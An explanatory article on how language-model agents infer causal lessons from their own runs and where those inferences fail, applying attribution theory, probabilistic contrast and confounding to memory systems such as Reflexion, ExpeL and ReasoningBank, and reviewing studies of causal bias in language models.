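# How AI agents infer causal lessons from their own runs, and how those inferences fail

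## How agents write lessons from their own runs

A language-model agent is a program that connects a large language model to an environment in which it can act, such as a website, a code repository or a game. The model reads what the environment returns, chooses an action, and repeats this until the task ends. Many agents also keep notes between tasks. After an attempt, a model reads the record of it, infers why it succeeded or failed, and writes the explanation down as a lesson for later attempts. Each such explanation is a causal judgement. Psychologists have studied how people make these judgements, and where they go wrong, since the middle of the twentieth century, and their work can help us examine the lessons agents write.

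### What an agent is and what a run contains

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one request to the next. An agent adds memory and other missing parts. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts an agent's abilities into reasoning, memory, planning and tool use. In the survey's account of a single step, the agent receives an observation, fetches related material from memory, reasons about both, makes a plan, acts through a tool, and updates its memory with what happened. On a website, the observation is usually a text outline of the page, and the action is a click or some typing.

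A run, or trajectory, is the full record of one attempt. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an instruction in ordinary language followed by a series of steps, each pairing what the agent observed with what it did. In the widely used ReAct format, the run also includes some reasoning that the agent writes before each action. A run usually ends with an outcome. It shows that a website was slow or a login had expired only if the environment returned some text about it.

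### One run, from the first click to the stored sentence

Suppose a company's agent has to download the March invoice from a supplier's website. The agent opens the site, follows a link to the invoices page and tries to click a button labelled "Download March", but the browser tool returns "element not found". The agent tries again, gets the same message, and reports that it could not get the file. A checking program finds no file and labels the run a failure.

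A model then reads the run together with the label. This step is called reflection, and the model call that performs it is called the writer. The writer may use the same model that acted, with different instructions. It produces the lesson "The click failed because the page had not loaded. Next time, wait before clicking." Its instructions also require advice that applies to other tasks, so a broader version goes into the memory bank, the store of past lessons: "On supplier websites, wait for the page to finish loading before clicking a download button."

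A week later the agent has to fetch a receipt from a different supplier. A search of the memory bank finds the similar invoice task, and the program pastes the lesson into the context, the text the model reads before it acts. The model call that acts with the lesson in its context is called the reader. The agent waits five seconds, clicks, and gets the receipt. This run may then produce another lesson.

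Only the context has changed, by one sentence, while the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the general cycle. Tasks arrive in a stream, and each ends with a reward between 0 and 1. A memory-writing module updates a textual memory using the run and, optionally, the reward.

### Where the outcome label comes from

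A run's label determines what the lesson has to explain. Often the label is only a pass or fail, with no indication of which step mattered, and often the agent has to assign it itself.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), one of the first systems of this kind, took feedback from different sources for different tasks. For questions with a known answer, it compared the agent's answer with the right one. For programming, the model wrote its own unit tests. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the environment signals only that a task is complete, so one version used a crude rule. The agent reflected if the same action had brought the same response for more than three cycles, or if the attempt had passed thirty actions. The quality of the feedback mattered a good deal. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% without tests or reflection,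 68% with both, and 52% with reflection but no tests. Shinn and colleagues concluded that, without tests, the agent could not tell when its program was already right and went on making harmful edits.

Later systems often use another model call to judge whether a run succeeded. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, found that their judge matched the true result 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks of WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks. Agent Workflow Memory is meant to learn only from successes, but *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) reports that about half the times it wrote a workflow on the shopping site, it started from a run that had failed (49.5% with a Gemini model, 52.3% with a GPT model).

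Ouyang and colleagues also simulated judges of varying accuracy and found similar task scores for accuracies between 70% and 90%. This is decent evidence that their system tolerates bad labels, but much weaker evidence that its lessons are correct, since a memory bank could help on average even if a fair share of its explanations were false.

### From "the click failed" to "because"

Anyone can check the description "The click returned 'element not found'" against the run. "The click failed because the page had not loaded" is a causal claim, which implies that the same click would have worked on a loaded page. The invoice run contains no such click, and other explanations fit just as well. The button may have had a different label, the supplier may not have issued the March invoice yet, or the account may have lacked permission. The later success with the receipt doesn't confirm the causal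 claim, because the agent might have got the receipt without waiting. The stored lesson also generalizes from one page on one afternoon to all supplier websites.

Psychologists call a judgement about what caused an outcome an attribution. Attribution theory began with Fritz Heider's 1958 book *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations*, which tried to set out the everyday reasoning people use to explain what they and others do. Heider grouped the causes people name into internal ones, which lie in the person (ability, effort), and external ones, which lie in the situation (a hard task, other people, luck). On this view, people infer causes from the behaviour and results they observe, and the inference can be more or less sound. Harold Kelley later described three kinds of comparison that can support it. For an agent, an internal cause is something in its own decisions or ability, such as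 misreading the page, and an external cause lies in the task, the tool, the user or the circumstances. An agent that misread the page can read more carefully next time, but if the supplier had not issued the invoice, clicking differently would not have helped, and the lesson about waiting will only slow down later tasks.

An example in the appendix to Shinn and colleagues' paper shows how easily the two kinds of statement get mixed. The agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picks up the mug from desk 1, where there is also a lamp, then goes to desk 2, where there is none, and twice tries to use the lamp, without effect. In its note afterwards, the agent blames the order of its search, saying it should have looked for the lamp first and then the mug. It also records that the lamp is on desk 1. On the retry, the agent goes to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

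But the agent took the mug first both times, so reversing the order cannot explain why the second attempt succeeded. The difference was that the agent stayed at the desk with the lamp. The note's description was correct and is probably why the second attempt succeeded. Its causal explanation looks wrong, but the success gave nobody a reason to question it, and Shinn and colleagues repeat it in their caption.

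### What each design gives the writer to read

In Reflexion, the agent writes a short first-person note using only a single failed run, its label, and any earlier notes on the same task. It keeps between one and three of these notes and uses them only to retry that task. The design is old for the field, but agents still use it as a component. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a household agent that keeps at most three such notes and drops the oldest first.

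Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) designed *ExpeL* to produce lessons that carry over from one task to another. The agent first works through a set of training tasks, retrying its failures as in Reflexion and collecting both failed and successful runs. The writer then compares a failed run with a successful run at the same task, and separately reads batches of successes from different tasks. It records what it learns in a single running list of rules, which it changes using the operations ADD, EDIT, UPVOTE and DOWNVOTE. A new rule starts with a score of two, gains a point when the writer upvotes or edits it, loses one with each downvote, and is deleted at zero. The reader gets the whole list, along with a few successful runs at similar tasks. The writer was GPT-4 and the reader was the weaker GPT-3.5.

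In a side experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave the writer the agent's own reflections along with the runs from which it drew its rules. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia, the success rate fell from 39% to 29%, barely above the 28% that the agent achieved with no lessons. They suggest that some reflections contained invented details and misled the writer. The result is limited evidence that an agent's explanations of its runs can make the lessons worse, because it comes from one benchmark and models from 2023.

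In Agent Workflow Memory, the writer reads only runs that the judge has marked as successes. It produces workflows, each with a short description of a goal and the steps that reach it. It replaces specific values with placeholders, so "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". Each workflow implies a causal claim that its steps bring about the result. Some of the steps may have been unnecessary, and a memory made only of successes holds little evidence about what happens without them. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) makes the related criticism that the method cannot learn from failures, recoveries or wasteful runs. The newer system uses these as well.

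ReasoningBank also uses both successes and failures, and the judge's label determines which instructions the writer receives. The writer must analyse why a successful run worked and extract strategies from it, or reflect on the causes of a failure and write preventive advice. A wrong label therefore makes the writer explain a success or failure that did not happen. Each run yields at most three items, each with a title, a one-sentence summary and a fuller statement of the lesson. The system adds new items to the old ones without pruning any. For a new task, it finds the most similar past task and copies the titles and contents of that task's items into the agent's system prompt, with an instruction to discuss at each step whether to use them.

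Full page descriptions are very long, so Ouyang and colleagues use the agent's reasoning text in place of its observations. A model or person explaining the run from that record therefore sees the website largely as the agent described it. The memory bank stores the original run alongside each lesson, but the reader receives only the lesson. A variant of the system gives the writer several runs at the same task and has the writer explain why some succeeded and others failed.

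Nearly all these designs favour general lessons. ExpeL's instructions forbid any mention of the trials because "all the rules should be GENERALLY APPLICABLE", and ReasoningBank's multi-run instructions rule out naming particular websites. This is sensible, since a note about one button on one page is of little use elsewhere, but the details the writer leaves out may be the conditions under which the lesson held. Sometimes the writer is not given those conditions at all. Ye and colleagues read the lessons that ReasoningBank produced in their tests and found frequent advice to use an API, a channel through which programs communicate with a website directly. The agent had only a browser, and the writer's instructions did not mention this.

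### Skills, and what current systems do

A skill is a reusable procedure, in text or code, that an agent extracts from its runs and loads in later tasks. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) made the idea prominent with *Voyager*, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing small programs. The agent runs a program, reads the game's messages and any errors, and revises the code. A separate GPT-4 call checks whether the task is done. If it is, the agent stores the program in a library under a description of what it does, and in later tasks it retrieves the five most relevant skills. If the task isn't done after four rounds of revision, the agent moves on to another one.

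Voyager had an advantage over the invoice agent because some of the game's messages included the cause of a failure, such as "I cannot make an iron chestplate because I need: 7 more iron ingots". The writer could copy this explanation instead of inferring one. Code is also useful because anyone can rerun it, though a program that worked once may fail in a different setting.

The field has since grown quickly. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers up to the end of May 2026, 103 of them from that year. In these papers, a "skill" can be a program, a lesson in prose, a SKILL.md package (a folder with a short description for choosing the skill, fuller instructions, and optional scripts), or a small trained add-on to the model, in which case the weights do change. The more developed systems separate proposing a skill from admitting it to the library. They may run its code, ask a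 model to judge it, or admit it on trial and withdraw it if results on recent tasks get worse. Some also merge duplicates and delete skills that no longer help. Li notes that the check available for prose lessons is mostly indirect, based on whether later tasks succeed.

Whatever its format, a lesson usually takes effect by being part of a model's input. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) says that in Voyager, Agent Workflow Memory, ExpeL and Reflexion, the stored item is an input to a language model that still decides each step. A model reading the invoice agent's lesson could have ignored the advice to wait, but it could not tell from that sentence alone whether the page had ever been slow.

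## What a record of runs can show about causes

To find out whether a slow page caused the invoice agent's failed click, someone would have to compare that run with others. They could try the same click on a page that had certainly loaded, or check whether other agents could download the file that afternoon. In the 1960s psychologists worked out which such comparisons support a causal explanation, and researchers in several fields expressed the same idea as a short formula. Most agents' records lack the comparisons needed.

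### Kelley's three comparisons

The social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people explain behaviour much as scientists explain data, by looking for a condition that is present when the effect occurs and absent when it doesn't. He called this the covariation principle and modelled it on analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides the variation in results among its possible sources. In Kelley's version, the sources are persons, the things they respond to (stimuli) and occasions. *The processes of causal attribution* (Kelley, 1973) restates the theory in two parts. Covariation applies when someone has seen the effect many times, and configuration applies when they have seen it once and must rely on general beliefs about how causes combine.

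McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, used the example "John laughs at the comedian". Consensus is whether other people laugh at this comedian too. Distinctiveness is whether John's laughter is special to this comedian, so it is low if John laughs at nearly all of them. Consistency is whether John has laughed at this comedian before. Each can be high or low, which gives eight patterns, and Kelley made predictions for three:

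- Few others laugh, John laughs at most comedians, and John always laughs at this one. The cause is something about John.
- Nearly everyone laughs, John laughs at few other comedians, and John always laughs at this one. The cause is the comedian.
- Few others laugh, John laughs at few other comedians, and John has rarely laughed at this one before. The cause lies in the circumstances.

The psychologists Cheng and Novick (1990), in *A Probabilistic Contrast Model of Causal Induction*, note that "circumstances" can mean either the occasion itself or a chance combination of person, stimulus and occasion. The occasion alone produces a distinct pattern, in which everyone laughs at everything, but only that night.

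McArthur tested the model on Yale students. Sixty-four of them read 16 sentences like the one about John, each with three facts that set consensus, distinctiveness and consistency high or low, and chose a cause for each. Another 23 students saw only the sentences. The answers fit Kelley's predictions well. When the facts matched his pattern for the person, 86% of answers named the person, compared with 24% among students who saw only the sentences. When the facts matched his pattern for the stimulus, 61% named the stimulus, compared with 18%.

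But the students gave the three kinds of fact unequal weight. Consistency accounted for 20% of the variance in the causes they chose, distinctiveness for 10% and consensus (facts about other people) for only 3%. Consensus had little effect even though McArthur had stated it about as strongly as possible ("almost everyone" or "hardly anyone"). Many later studies also found that people made little use of consensus, but others found conditions under which this was no longer true.

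Cheng and Novick suggest that the students may have reasoned sensibly, but from their own assumptions about facts the problems left out. For example, the statement that everyone laughed at this comedian tonight leaves open how those people respond to other comedians, or on other nights. To test this explanation, Cheng and Novick gave 91 students problems that specified every combination of person, stimulus and occasion, and concluded that these students' inferences were unbiased. This is good evidence that people can use consensus when no information is missing. It is weaker evidence about ordinary life, where, as the paper acknowledges, some information is almost always missing. McArthur's method was also limited, because it supplied the facts and so could not show whether people would look for them unprompted.

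### The same comparisons for an agent

None of these psychologists was writing about software, so applying Kelley's three cues to agents is an analogy they did not make. The obvious version treats the agent as the person, the task or tool as the stimulus, and each attempt as an occasion. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) draws on Cheng and Novick and tests language models on working out which variables determine an output, but it does not use Kelley's cues.

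For the failed invoice download, consensus means whether other agents fail on the same page, distinctiveness means whether this agent fails only on this supplier's site, and consistency means whether it fails again when it repeats the task. The first three rows below follow Kelley's patterns, and the last follows Cheng and Novick's pattern for the occasion alone.

| Do other agents fail here? | Does this agent fail on other sites? | Does it fail here every time? | Where the cause probably lies |
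|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | In the agent, which may misread buttons |
| Yes | No | Yes | In the site or task, if the supplier has not issued the invoice |
| No | No | No | In a chance combination, such as one badly aimed click |
| Yes | Yes | No | In the occasion, such as a network outage |

McArthur points out that the meaning of consensus depends on who the other people are, which is a serious problem for agents. Five agents that run on the same model may all misread the same button, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the site is at fault. Consistency depends on what counts as the same agent. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so two attempts from an identical start can go differently, and repeating a task is a good way to separate luck from a stable weakness. But an agent that retries with a new lesson in its context has changed, so its retry is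 not a repetition in Kelley's sense.

A single run provides none of the three comparisons. Kelley pictured the evidence as a cube, with persons, stimuli and occasions along its sides, and a run fills only one cell. Some runs do include small repetitions. The invoice agent, for example, clicked twice and got the same message both times. That is slight evidence against a momentary glitch, but the clicks came moments apart on the same page, so nearly every other possible cause was present both times.

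A memory bank provides more evidence. It holds the agent's attempts at other tasks, which give some idea of distinctiveness, and if it keeps retries, they give something close to consistency. It has no information about consensus unless the developers pool runs from different agents. McArthur suspected that people explaining their own behaviour are in a similar position. They already know how they respond to other things, so learning how other people respond might tell them more than it tells an observer.

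ExpeL, a system from Zhao and colleagues, gives the model that writes its lessons a failed run and a successful run at the same task to compare. However, two long runs can differ in dozens of ways, and any of those differences could explain why one failed and the other succeeded.

### Measuring a contrast

With enough runs, one can put a number on the comparison. The usual measure, contingency or ΔP, is the success rate when some factor is present minus the success rate when it is absent:

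ΔP = P(success | factor) − P(success | no factor)

If downloads succeed in 8 of 10 runs where the agent waits first and in 6 of 10 where it doesn't, ΔP for waiting is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. In Cheng and Novick's probabilistic contrast model, people judge something to be a cause when this difference is large enough to notice. The sign of the difference indicates whether the factor promotes the outcome (positive) or prevents it (negative).

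The model also covers causes that work only in combination, measuring their effect as a difference between two differences. Suppose waiting raises the success rate from 40% to 90% on slow sites and leaves it at 90% on fast ones. The contrast for waiting is 0.5 on slow sites and zero on fast ones, so the contrast for the combination of waiting and a slow site is 0.5 minus zero, or 0.5. The invoice agent's stored lesson, "On supplier websites, wait", omits the condition that the site is slow.

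The answer also depends on which events one compares. Cheng and Novick (1992), in *Covariation in Natural Causal Induction*, call these events the focal set. In their example, people ask why a forest burned. Oxygen was present on every occasion they have in mind, so they can't compute a contrast between cases with and without it. Lightning was present on only some of those occasions, so they call lightning the cause and treat oxygen as an enabling condition. A valid login could be an enabling condition for an agent. If the agent was logged in during every run in its memory bank, comparing those runs can't reveal that the login mattered, and whoever writes the lesson has little reason to mention it. The lesson may then fail the first time a login expires.

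Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, stresses that an explanation compares what happened with a contrast case. "Why did the download fail?" can mean why it failed here when it worked on another site, or why it failed today when it worked last month. These questions can have different correct answers, and a writer given only the run and the word "failure" has to guess which one to answer.

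### When a useless step looks useful

Even a large ΔP can mislead. Suppose an agent rereads the page before its final click in 30 of 40 easy tasks but only 10 of 40 hard ones, because it tends to run short of steps on hard tasks. The results are as follows.

| Tasks | Success with the step | Success without it | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 27 of 30 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 0 |
| Hard | 3 of 10 (30%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 0 |
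| All | 30 of 40 (75%) | 18 of 40 (45%) | 0.30 |

Rereading does not change the agent's success rate on easy tasks or on hard ones. But when the runs are pooled, rereading looks like one of the agent's best habits, because most runs with it are on easy tasks and most runs without it are on hard ones. Task difficulty is a confounder, a factor that affects both whether the agent rereads and whether it succeeds.

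Cheng and Novick describe the standard remedy, which is to test a factor separately in cases where the suspected common cause is present and cases where it is absent. A drop in a barometer's reading goes with storms, but the link should vanish when occasions with and without a fall in air pressure are examined separately. If a factor's contrast is close to zero in both groups, the factor is a spurious cause. Splitting the runs by difficulty applies the same test to the example, but this requires a record of difficulty, which a pass-or-fail label does not include.

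Splitting runs by the wrong factor can hide a real effect. If waiting helps because it lets a page finish loading, then among runs in which the page had loaded, waiting will appear to do nothing, even though it was the reason many of those pages loaded. The factor used for splitting should normally be one that was settled before the agent acted. Pooled and separated data can also disagree for reasons other than confounding. Dong, Cai and Zhao show that Simpson's paradox, the best-known family of such cases, can also arise when the units in the data affect one another. Runs that share a memory bank affect one another because a lesson from one run changes the next.

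A writer that reads only successes, as in Agent Workflow Memory, would get 48 runs, 30 of which contain the rereading step, and would probably store the step as part of the workflow. But on easy tasks, the step appears in 75% of successes (27 of 36) and also in 75% of all runs. The step may be common among successes only because the agent takes it often.

The writer cannot correct this from its own record, because every run it reads succeeded. The success rate is 100% with or without the step, so ΔP is zero for any step that some runs include and others omit, whether or not it helps. *From Covariation to Causation* (Cheng, 1997) gives a medical example of an uninformative zero. To test Cheng for food allergies, a doctor scratched a grid of spots on the skin and put a different food on each. Hives broke out at every spot. Cheng turned out to be allergic to scratches as well, so the test could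 not show which foods mattered. Similarly, when every run succeeds, the record cannot show which steps promote success.

Conversely, a writer that reads only failures would see that the agent did not reread the page in 22 of 32 runs, and could easily conclude that this caused the failures.

### Success after a retry

Reflexion-style systems have the agent reflect on a failure and then try again, and a successful retry seems to confirm the reflection. Suppose that every attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 and that the agent learns nothing from reflecting. After 100 failures, about 60 retries would still succeed, so about 60 reflections would seem to have worked, even if some contradicted each other. With up to three retries per task, about 94 of the 100 tasks would eventually succeed, since the chance of three more failures is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%.

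An agent can just as easily reject a useful lesson because the next run failed. A lesson that raises the success rate from 60% to 70% will still be followed by failure 30% of the time, so a single later run is poor evidence for or against a lesson.

The success rate after reflection should be compared with the rate on retries of the same failed tasks without reflection, but few agents collect such retries during ordinary use. Comparing it with the rate on first attempts makes reflection look worse than it is, because the tasks an agent fails are harder than average. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks, each with a 90% chance of success, and 100 hard ones, each with a 30% chance. It should solve 120 of the 200, or 60%, and fail 10 easy tasks and 70 hard ones. If it retries those 80 tasks after reflecting but has learned nothing, it should solve 9 of the easy ones and 21 of the hard ones,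 or 37.5%. The drop from 60% to 37.5% would make the reflections seem harmful even though they had no effect.

### An agent's actions are not observations

A lesson advises the agent to take a step, so it should be based on the success rate to expect when the agent takes that step because of the advice. That rate can differ from the success rate among past runs that happened to include the step. Statisticians call the first case intervening and the second observing, and they write *do* in front of any variable that someone sets deliberately.

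In the rereading example, knowing that a run contains the step should raise the estimated chance of success to 75%, because the task was probably easy. Making the agent reread on every task would not make any task easier. Half the tasks are easy and half are hard, so the expected success rate would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%, the same as if the agent never reread. In symbols, P(success | step) is 0.75 but P(success | do(step)) is 0.60. The second figure comes from back-door adjustment, which averages over the confounder, here task difficulty, in the proportions in which it naturally occurs.

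*Shaking the foundations* (2021), by Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, shows how a model that generates its own actions can confuse taking an action with observing one. In the paper's example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from a record of the expert's choices. The model works perfectly as a predictor. When it sees the expert open box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there.

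Then the model has to choose for itself, without knowing where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of one half and picks box 1. If it treats this choice as it treated the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. Had it picked box 2, it would have become equally certain of box 2. The correct probability is still one half, because a choice made without knowing where the prize is gives no information about its location. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion and conclude that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects".

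The false belief can persist even after the model sees poor results. In a small simulation, Ortega and colleagues had a model imitate an expert choosing among five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. When the model treated its own past choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them, and in two of three runs of twenty rounds it settled on a wrong machine. In one of those two runs, it kept playing the same machine despite collecting only five rewards. When it treated its choices as interventions, it explored more and in all three runs ended up mostly playing the best machine. Three runs of each kind are only an illustration, but the derivation does not depend on them.

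A language model's actions include the words it writes. If the invoice agent writes "the page is still loading" in its reasoning, that sentence is a guess until something on the page supports it. A later model call may read the sentence as a report of the page and treat the guess as evidence. The risk is greatest when the writer sees the agent's reasoning instead of its observations, as in ReasoningBank.

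Ortega and colleagues also explain that the error does little damage when the observations reveal the hidden fact, for instance because the page displays a loading symbol. The model's own words then add almost nothing to its beliefs, but they can matter a great deal when the observations are ambiguous. Training can also teach a model the distinction by having it choose an action and then correcting it with the one an expert would have taken. So the paper gives a reason to expect this mistake, but little information about how often present-day agents make it.

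Old runs remain confounded even when their actions are treated as interventions, because the agent chose each action after looking at the task, and someone who reads the run later may not know what the agent saw. Ortega and colleagues note that predicting the effect of an intervention requires knowing the causal structure, which a bare list of actions and outcomes doesn't contain.

### When one run is enough

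The oldest objection to covariation models is that covariation isn't causation. Cheng gives the example of a sun that rises after the rooster crows and at no other time. ΔP is at its maximum, yet nobody thinks the crowing makes the sun rise. Many psychologists have argued from such cases that people infer a cause only when they know of a mechanism that could produce the effect.

Cheng agrees that people use such knowledge but finds the argument circular as an account of how they first learn causes. Unless knowledge of mechanisms is innate, people presumably acquired it from experience. Anyone who has noticed that loud noises don't lift tables has grounds to dismiss the rooster as a cause. This seems right, and it suggests that knowledge of a mechanism often stands in for comparisons that somebody made earlier.

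Another basic weakness of Kelley's model, according to Lamb and Lalljee, is that it is vague about where candidate causes come from. This criticism applies strongly to agents, because a writer that never considers that suppliers may issue invoices late will not test the idea, however many runs it reads. Ahn, Marsh and Luhmann, in *Dynamic Interpretations of Covariation Data*, object that ΔP gives each kind of event a fixed role. A run in which the agent waited and succeeded always counts in favour of waiting, even if the record shows that the page had finished loading before the wait began and a sensible reader would therefore give the run no weight.

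Background knowledge also changes how much data one needs to infer a cause. *Bayes and blickets*, a set of experiments with children and adults, found that people's judgements depended on how common they expected causes to be and on whether they thought a cause always produces its effect or only sometimes does. One successful download without a permission refutes the claim that lacking it always blocks the download, but one successful click during slow loading is only weak evidence against the claim that slow loading sometimes blocks clicks.

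Under the right conditions, then, a single run can be enough to infer a cause. Cheng and Novick discuss rats that learn to avoid a new food after one bout of illness. The rat's lifetime of meals that did not make it ill provides the comparison, because it shows how rarely illness follows a meal without the new food. A good error message also draws on earlier knowledge. When the Voyager agent gets a message in Minecraft that it needs seven more iron ingots, the message comes from a program that has just checked the agent's ingredients. The programmer already knew what the recipe required, so the agent does not need to try crafting with different amounts of iron.

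An error message justifies a causal lesson when it comes from the check that blocked the action, identifies the missing condition, and appears only when that condition is missing. Even then, it may identify only the first of several obstacles. An agent told that it lacks iron may collect some and then find that it also lacks a crafting table. Some messages are misleading by design. For example, some websites return "not found" when a page exists but the visitor doesn't have permission to see it.

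The invoice agent's "element not found" message does not meet these conditions, because it appears no matter why the button is missing. The agent could have ruled out some possible causes while it was still on the site, for example by checking whether the list of invoices included March.

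## Which evidence language models weigh when they judge causes

A record with the right comparisons is useful only if the model reading it uses them. Researchers have tested whether models do this by giving them facts and asking for a causal judgement, much as McArthur did with her students. The results seem to depend heavily on whether the model can reason in writing before it answers. Most of the experiments that found large errors let the model answer only with a number or a letter.

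### A medicine that makes no difference

The most direct test concerns ΔP, the difference a factor makes to the success rate. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adapts a task from experimental psychology. Participants learn which patients took a medicine and which recovered, then rate the medicine's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The recovery rate is the same with and without the medicine, so ΔP is zero, and psychologists treat 0 as the correct rating. People often give a higher rating, an error called the illusion of causality.

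Carro and colleagues generated 1,000 such scenarios, each a list of 20 to 100 patients. Some used real treatments, such as paracetamol for fever or acupuncture for back pain. Others used unnamed or invented ones, such as "Glimber" for "Drizzlemorn" disorder. The researchers told each model to act as a doctor or medical researcher and to answer with only a number. The average rating was 75.7 from GPT-4o-Mini, 40.5 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33.1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro. None of GPT-4o-Mini's ratings were 0, compared with 4.6% of Claude's and 20.5% of Gemini's.

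Some features of the test raise these ratings. The prompt defined 50 as "quite effective", so a model that tends to answer near the middle of a scale will seem to judge the medicine effective. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme answers. The scale also has no negative values, so uncertainty about the effect can only raise the average.

Small samples are another problem. The scenario printed in the paper lists 26 patients who took the medicine, of whom 13 recovered, and six who didn't take it, of whom three recovered. (The accompanying table gives different counts, but ΔP is zero there too.) With only six untreated patients, the standard error of the difference is about 23 percentage points, so a medicine that raised the recovery rate by 20 points could easily have produced this list. A careful doctor might rate the medicine somewhat above 0, and would certainly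 do so for paracetamol, which is known to reduce fever. This could explain ratings of 15 or 20, and perhaps Gemini's 33, but it can hardly explain 75.7, which is about halfway between "quite effective" and "totally effective".

The bigger weakness is that Carro and colleagues included no medicines that worked or did harm for comparison. The experiment therefore can't show whether GPT-4o-Mini used the evidence but scored generously, and would have given effective medicines a higher score such as 95, or ignored the untreated patients, and would have given effective medicines 76 as well. No people rated the same lists, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models from 2026, so the finding covers only three models from 2024 that had to answer immediately.

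*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and broader study by the same group, included a task without a rating scale. The same three models wrote news headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about spurious correlations. When the prompt told the model to act as a journalist, 35.4% of GPT-4o-Mini's headlines claimed or suggested a causal link, as did 28.9% of Gemini's and 17.5% of Claude's. An earlier study of press releases written by people had found exaggeration in 22%. The models were thus roughly as prone to the error as people on this task, although the two sets of texts weren't matched. Claude did best here, whereas Gemini had done best on the ratings, so a single underlying tendency is less likely to explain both results. Some of the headlines, such as "Is Your Name Niko? It Might Be Affecting Mastercard's Stock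 Prices!", may have been jokes.

### Reasoning before answering

Hu and colleagues give the main reason to doubt that current models judge causes as badly as the medicine ratings suggest. They showed models a table recording, for each trial, the outcome and which variables were on or off, with three to sixteen variables per problem. Exactly two variables determined the outcome, by a known type of rule such as "both must be on", and the model had to name them. Every problem contained enough trials to identify the pair.

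DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, was nearly perfect on every type of rule. When the outcome depended on whether two variables matched, DeepSeek-V3, which wrote out its steps but lacked that training, did worse as the number of variables grew. When the model had to answer immediately, accuracy fell quickly to chance or zero.

The models' written reasoning also shows that, with few variables, they mostly checked each pair in turn against the trials. With many, they tended to go through the trials and cross off pairs that didn't fit. Sixteen variables make 120 possible pairs, so crossing them off this way can save a lot of work. It is also a good way to read a set of runs, because it starts with several candidate causes and eliminates those that don't fit the evidence.

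These results suggest that the ban on explanations caused much of the poor performance in the medicine task. But Hu and colleagues' problems were easier, because the same inputs always produced the same outcome and there was always a pair to find. No model had to conclude that nothing in the table mattered, which was the correct conclusion about the medicine. An agent's writer is in a similar position when it is told to explain why a run failed, which implies that the run contains an answer.

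### Recent results and welcome results

An agent sees its results one at a time, so it matters whether a model weighs early and late results equally. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people play games of 100 rounds. In each round, the player chose one of two options and then saw the results of both. In one game, option A always gave 0 points, while option B gave 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise. B loses 0.1 points per round on average, but people chose it 71% of the time and the models chose it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and how the prompt presented the history.

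The sequence of choices shows that people and models do not share a tendency to neglect rare losses, although these averages suggest that they do. After B lost 10 points, the models mostly avoided it for one round and then returned to it almost as if the loss had not occurred. People were most willing to choose B three rounds after a loss and then became more cautious again, which Horowitz and Plonsky attribute to a search for patterns. Across four games, the rule "choose whatever paid more last time" matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, compared with 67% of people's. Putting the complete history into every prompt helped only a little, even though the model could then have calculated each option's average.

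If a lesson writer behaved like this, its judgment about waiting before a click would depend mostly on the latest download. However, the models were small and had to reply with a single letter, and choosing an option is a different task from explaining a result.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found almost the opposite pattern. In a bandit task, a player repeatedly chooses between options that resemble slot machines and normally learns only what the chosen one paid. The paper describes each model's behaviour with a learning rate, which measures how far one result moves the estimate of an option's value. When neither option was better, typical rates were only 0.09 to 0.22, but the models almost always chose whichever option was slightly ahead. A few lucky early results could therefore determine which option a model kept choosing. The rates rose to between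 0.17 and 0.33 when one option was better.

Differences in feedback may explain the disagreement. Horowitz and Plonsky's players continued to see what the rejected option would have paid, whereas a player who abandons an option early in a bandit task sees no later results that could improve its record. Agents are usually in the second situation, because a run in which the agent waited doesn't show what would have happened if it hadn't.

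Models can also give good and bad results different weights. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude 1.3, a model that is now long out of date, choose between slot machines that paid 50 cents or nothing. They described its choices with a standard learning equation:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

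The learning rate α can have one value when a result is better than expected and another when it is worse. The best-fitting values were 0.87 for better results and 0.10 for worse ones. If the estimate for a machine is 25 cents, a win raises it to about 47 cents, while a loss lowers it only to 22.5 cents. People show the same asymmetry, but less strongly.

When the prompt also revealed what the machine Claude had not chosen would have paid, the asymmetry reversed for that machine, and bad news counted for more than good news. When the prompt said that someone else had made the choice, the asymmetry disappeared. Claude therefore gave extra weight to evidence that its own choices had been right.

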